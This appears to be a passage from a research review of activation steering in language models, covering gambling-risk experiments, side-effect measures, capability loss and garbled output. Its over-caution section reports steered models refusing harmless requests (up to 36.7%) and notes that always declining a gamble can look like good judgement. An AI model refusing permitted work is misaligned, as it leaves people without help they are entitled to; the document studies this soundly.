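The instruction cut the gap between free and fixed betting from 76 to 40 percentage points on Llama, from 14 to about zero on Gemma, and from 20 to 2 on Gemini. Although the instruction comes close to stating what the model should do, Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half of its free-choice games.

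Fixing the bet size worked better on Llama, cutting bankruptcies from 82% to 6% without any instruction. Much of that effect comes from games with no bets, since Llama placed a bet in only 56 of the 100 fixed-stake games and Gemma in only 21. Fixed stakes can still be risky. In a separate test with all five optional lines in the prompt, Gemini went bankrupt in 8% of games with a fixed $10 stake and in 66% with a fixed $50 stake.

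Lee and colleagues did not directly compare steering with the instruction or the fixed stake. The steering results cover single decisions from the middle of recorded games, while the results for the other two methods cover whole games. Ranking the three would require playing complete games from the same starting balance with each method alone and in combination.

Steering requires access to the model's internal state, which the makers of the study's four commercial models do not offer. A prompt can be used with any model, but its effect depends on the model following it. The game can enforce a betting limit regardless of the model's output.

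### CorrSteer and the side-effect ratio

A method can raise a model's average score and still spoil many answers that were right before. *CorrSteer*, the method with which Cho and colleagues increased refusals of harmful requests, comes with a way to measure this. It scores each feature by the correlation between its activity and success:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(y))

Here y records whether an answer succeeded, and zᵢ is usually the feature's highest activation on the tokens of that answer. The main version adds the best feature from each layer. A pruned version keeps only the features that improve results on a separate set of questions.

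The side-effect ratio is

(right answers that became wrong) / (all answers that changed between right and wrong)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, *CorrSteer* corrected 697 of Gemma-2-2B's wrong answers and made 182 right answers wrong, so 21% of these changes were harmful. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 answers and made 1,108 wrong, so 41% of its changes were harmful. The net gains were almost identical, at 515 and 508 answers, but fine-tuning made about three times as many changes.

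The method lowered average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, from 54.4% to 40.3%, a side-effect ratio of 0.74. Results varied widely between runs. The pruned version lost only about one point. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps need different steering, which a fixed vector can't provide.

The ratio is a limited measure of harm. It covers only the questions in the test set, so an edit could score 0 on MMLU and still ruin the model's arithmetic. It also depends on the model's accuracy before the edit, because if the model is already right 95% of the time, an edit can fix few answers and break many.

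### Lost ability and broken text

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) includes an early test of how much steering reduces general ability. The researchers clamped a single feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Clamping it at 10 lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.8% to 58.6% and GSM8K accuracy from 82.5% to 70.0%. At 12, the scores fell to 36.0% and 35.6%. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so refusals don't explain the loss. A system prompt about safety left the scores almost unchanged, at 68.0% and 83.5%.

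Steering doesn't always cause such a large loss. In a later test of *CorrSteer* on Gemma-2-2B, refusal steering at normal strength lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points. This method adds features at their average activation in successful answers and doesn't steer any prompt token before the last. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the smaller loss.

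Strong doses can break a model's output in several ways. One is dilution. In Gemma and Llama, each layer rescales the state to a standard length before using it. If the state has length L and an edit of length a is at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the original content by a factor of

L / √(L² + a²)

An edit as long as the state leaves the original content at 71% of its strength, and one three times as long leaves it at 32%. Dilution alone can't explain the unreadable replies in the betting experiments, because even if the six edits at the largest dose all pointed in the same direction, their combined length would be 54% of the state's, which would leave the original content at 88%.

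A second problem is that the edited state may be unlike anything in the model's training, so later layers can respond to it unpredictably. Using natural strengths does not rule this out. When Cho and colleagues replaced their selected features with random ones, MMLU accuracy dropped to 6.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the edit probably stopped the model from giving a valid answer letter.

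Errors also accumulate as the model writes, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. If an edit gives every token a 1% chance of permanently derailing the text, only 37% of 100-token replies will stay on track. A test that checks only one answer token would miss nearly all of this damage. In AxBench, raising the steering strength made answers follow the instruction less well with every method, not just SAEs.

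### What happens to unreadable replies

Broken replies can also distort the measured effect of an edit. Suppose that the model stops in 60 of 100 replies and bets a fifth of its balance in the other 40, so the average bet ratio is 0.08. A strong edit changes no decisions but garbles 30 of the replies in which the model stops. If the researcher discards the garbled replies, the average rises to 0.114, an increase of more than 40% that doesn't reflect any change in risk-taking.

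Counting unreadable replies as stops gives the right average in this example but not in general. If the edit garbles 20 of the bets instead, the average is 0.05 when those replies are discarded and 0.04 when they are counted as stops, although the model's decisions still average 0.08.

A researcher can avoid the choice by reporting a range. If a share u of the replies is unreadable and the others average m, the true average lies between

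(1 − u)m and (1 − u)m + u

because a bet can be anything from nothing to the whole balance. The width of the range is u. At the limits that Lee and colleagues set for the slot machine, it could reach 0.2 for Gemma and 0.5 for Llama, compared with a steering effect of about 0.14 on Gemma between doses of 0 and 3. These are worst cases, and many doses may have produced far fewer unreadable replies. When comparing prompts, the researchers also counted unreadable replies as stops, which changed the difference between Llama's slopes from −0.016 to −0.012. They report no such check for the direction's main effect.

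Prompting largely avoids this problem. In the experiment with the expected-value instruction, the program that read the replies made 4 errors in 9,463 decisions.

### Predicting side effects

Measuring side effects for every candidate feature takes many runs. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict them from properties measurable before steering. These include how close other features' directions are to the feature's own, which features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction affects the output tokens under the logit lens.

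Duan measured two kinds of side effect. Stability describes whether a feature pushes the output the same way in different contexts. It is the average of

|cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

where Δᵢ is the change in the token scores in context i and Δ̄ is the average change. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the token scores.

The predictions came from a ridge regression on 300 features per model. Their rank correlation with the number of later features disturbed was 0.56 for GPT-2 small, 0.61 for Pythia-70M, 0.38 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Duan used the predictions to pick "clean" and "messy" features not used in the fitting, and steered with both groups on new text.

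| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

On Llama, the clean features caused about a quarter less collateral change for the same effect on the output. But their stability was only 0.22, so a feature's effect in one context is a poor predictor of its effect in another. A gambling feature would therefore still need testing in several games, even with a good prediction.

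The doses were also very small. Duan added each direction once, at the last token, with a dose of 1, whereas *Steering LLMs?* clamped features of Gemma-2-9B at values from 100 to 575. On GPT-2, the advantage in collateral had already weakened at a dose of 2. The screening may help to choose between features at small doses, but it is untested at doses large enough to break the text.

### Over-caution

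In the gambling study's losing games, the best decision is to leave at once, so a model that always leaves gets a perfect score even if it would refuse any gamble. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt in the experiment that tested the expected-value instruction, whether or not they received the instruction. This could be because they judged the game well or because they would have declined a good one too.

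A small change to the slot machine would distinguish timidity from better judgement. If a win paid four times the stake instead of three, a $10 bet would on average return $12, and declining it would cost $2. A researcher could then subtract the share of bets accepted on the original, losing machine from the share accepted on the winning one. The result is 1 for a player who always chooses the higher expected value, and 0 for one who always bets or always leaves. An edit that lowers both shares equally makes the model more timid without improving its judgement.

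Bet size would still matter on the winning machine. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked. With p = 0.3 and b = 3, f is 0.067, or about $6.70 out of $100. Good steering would therefore reduce reckless bets on this machine while leaving small ones in place.

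The instruction that worked on the losing machine would be false on the winning one, so it would have to ask the model to work out the odds first. A steering vector doesn't adjust to the odds and would push the model towards caution on both machines. The lottery that Fan and colleagues used could already reveal this fault, because a model that prefers a sure 50 tokens to a 50% chance of 180 gives up 40 tokens on average.

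Researchers who study refusals test for both errors by counting the harmful requests a model refuses and the harmless ones it refuses by mistake. Cho and colleagues did this on Gemma-2-2B at several multiples of *CorrSteer*'s normal strength.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
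| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At normal strength, the model's refusal rate rose by 14 percentage points on harmful requests but by nearly 20 on harmless ones. The paper reports elsewhere that over-refusal stays low, but that result probably comes from features chosen using the over-refusal test itself. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 only added mistaken refusals.

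At double steering strength, mistaken refusals fell to 6.5% because the model had collapsed and hardly refused anything. In a test with only harmless requests, this would have looked like an improvement. A low bankruptcy rate in losing gambling games can be misread in the same way, because a model too damaged to name a wager can't go bankrupt.
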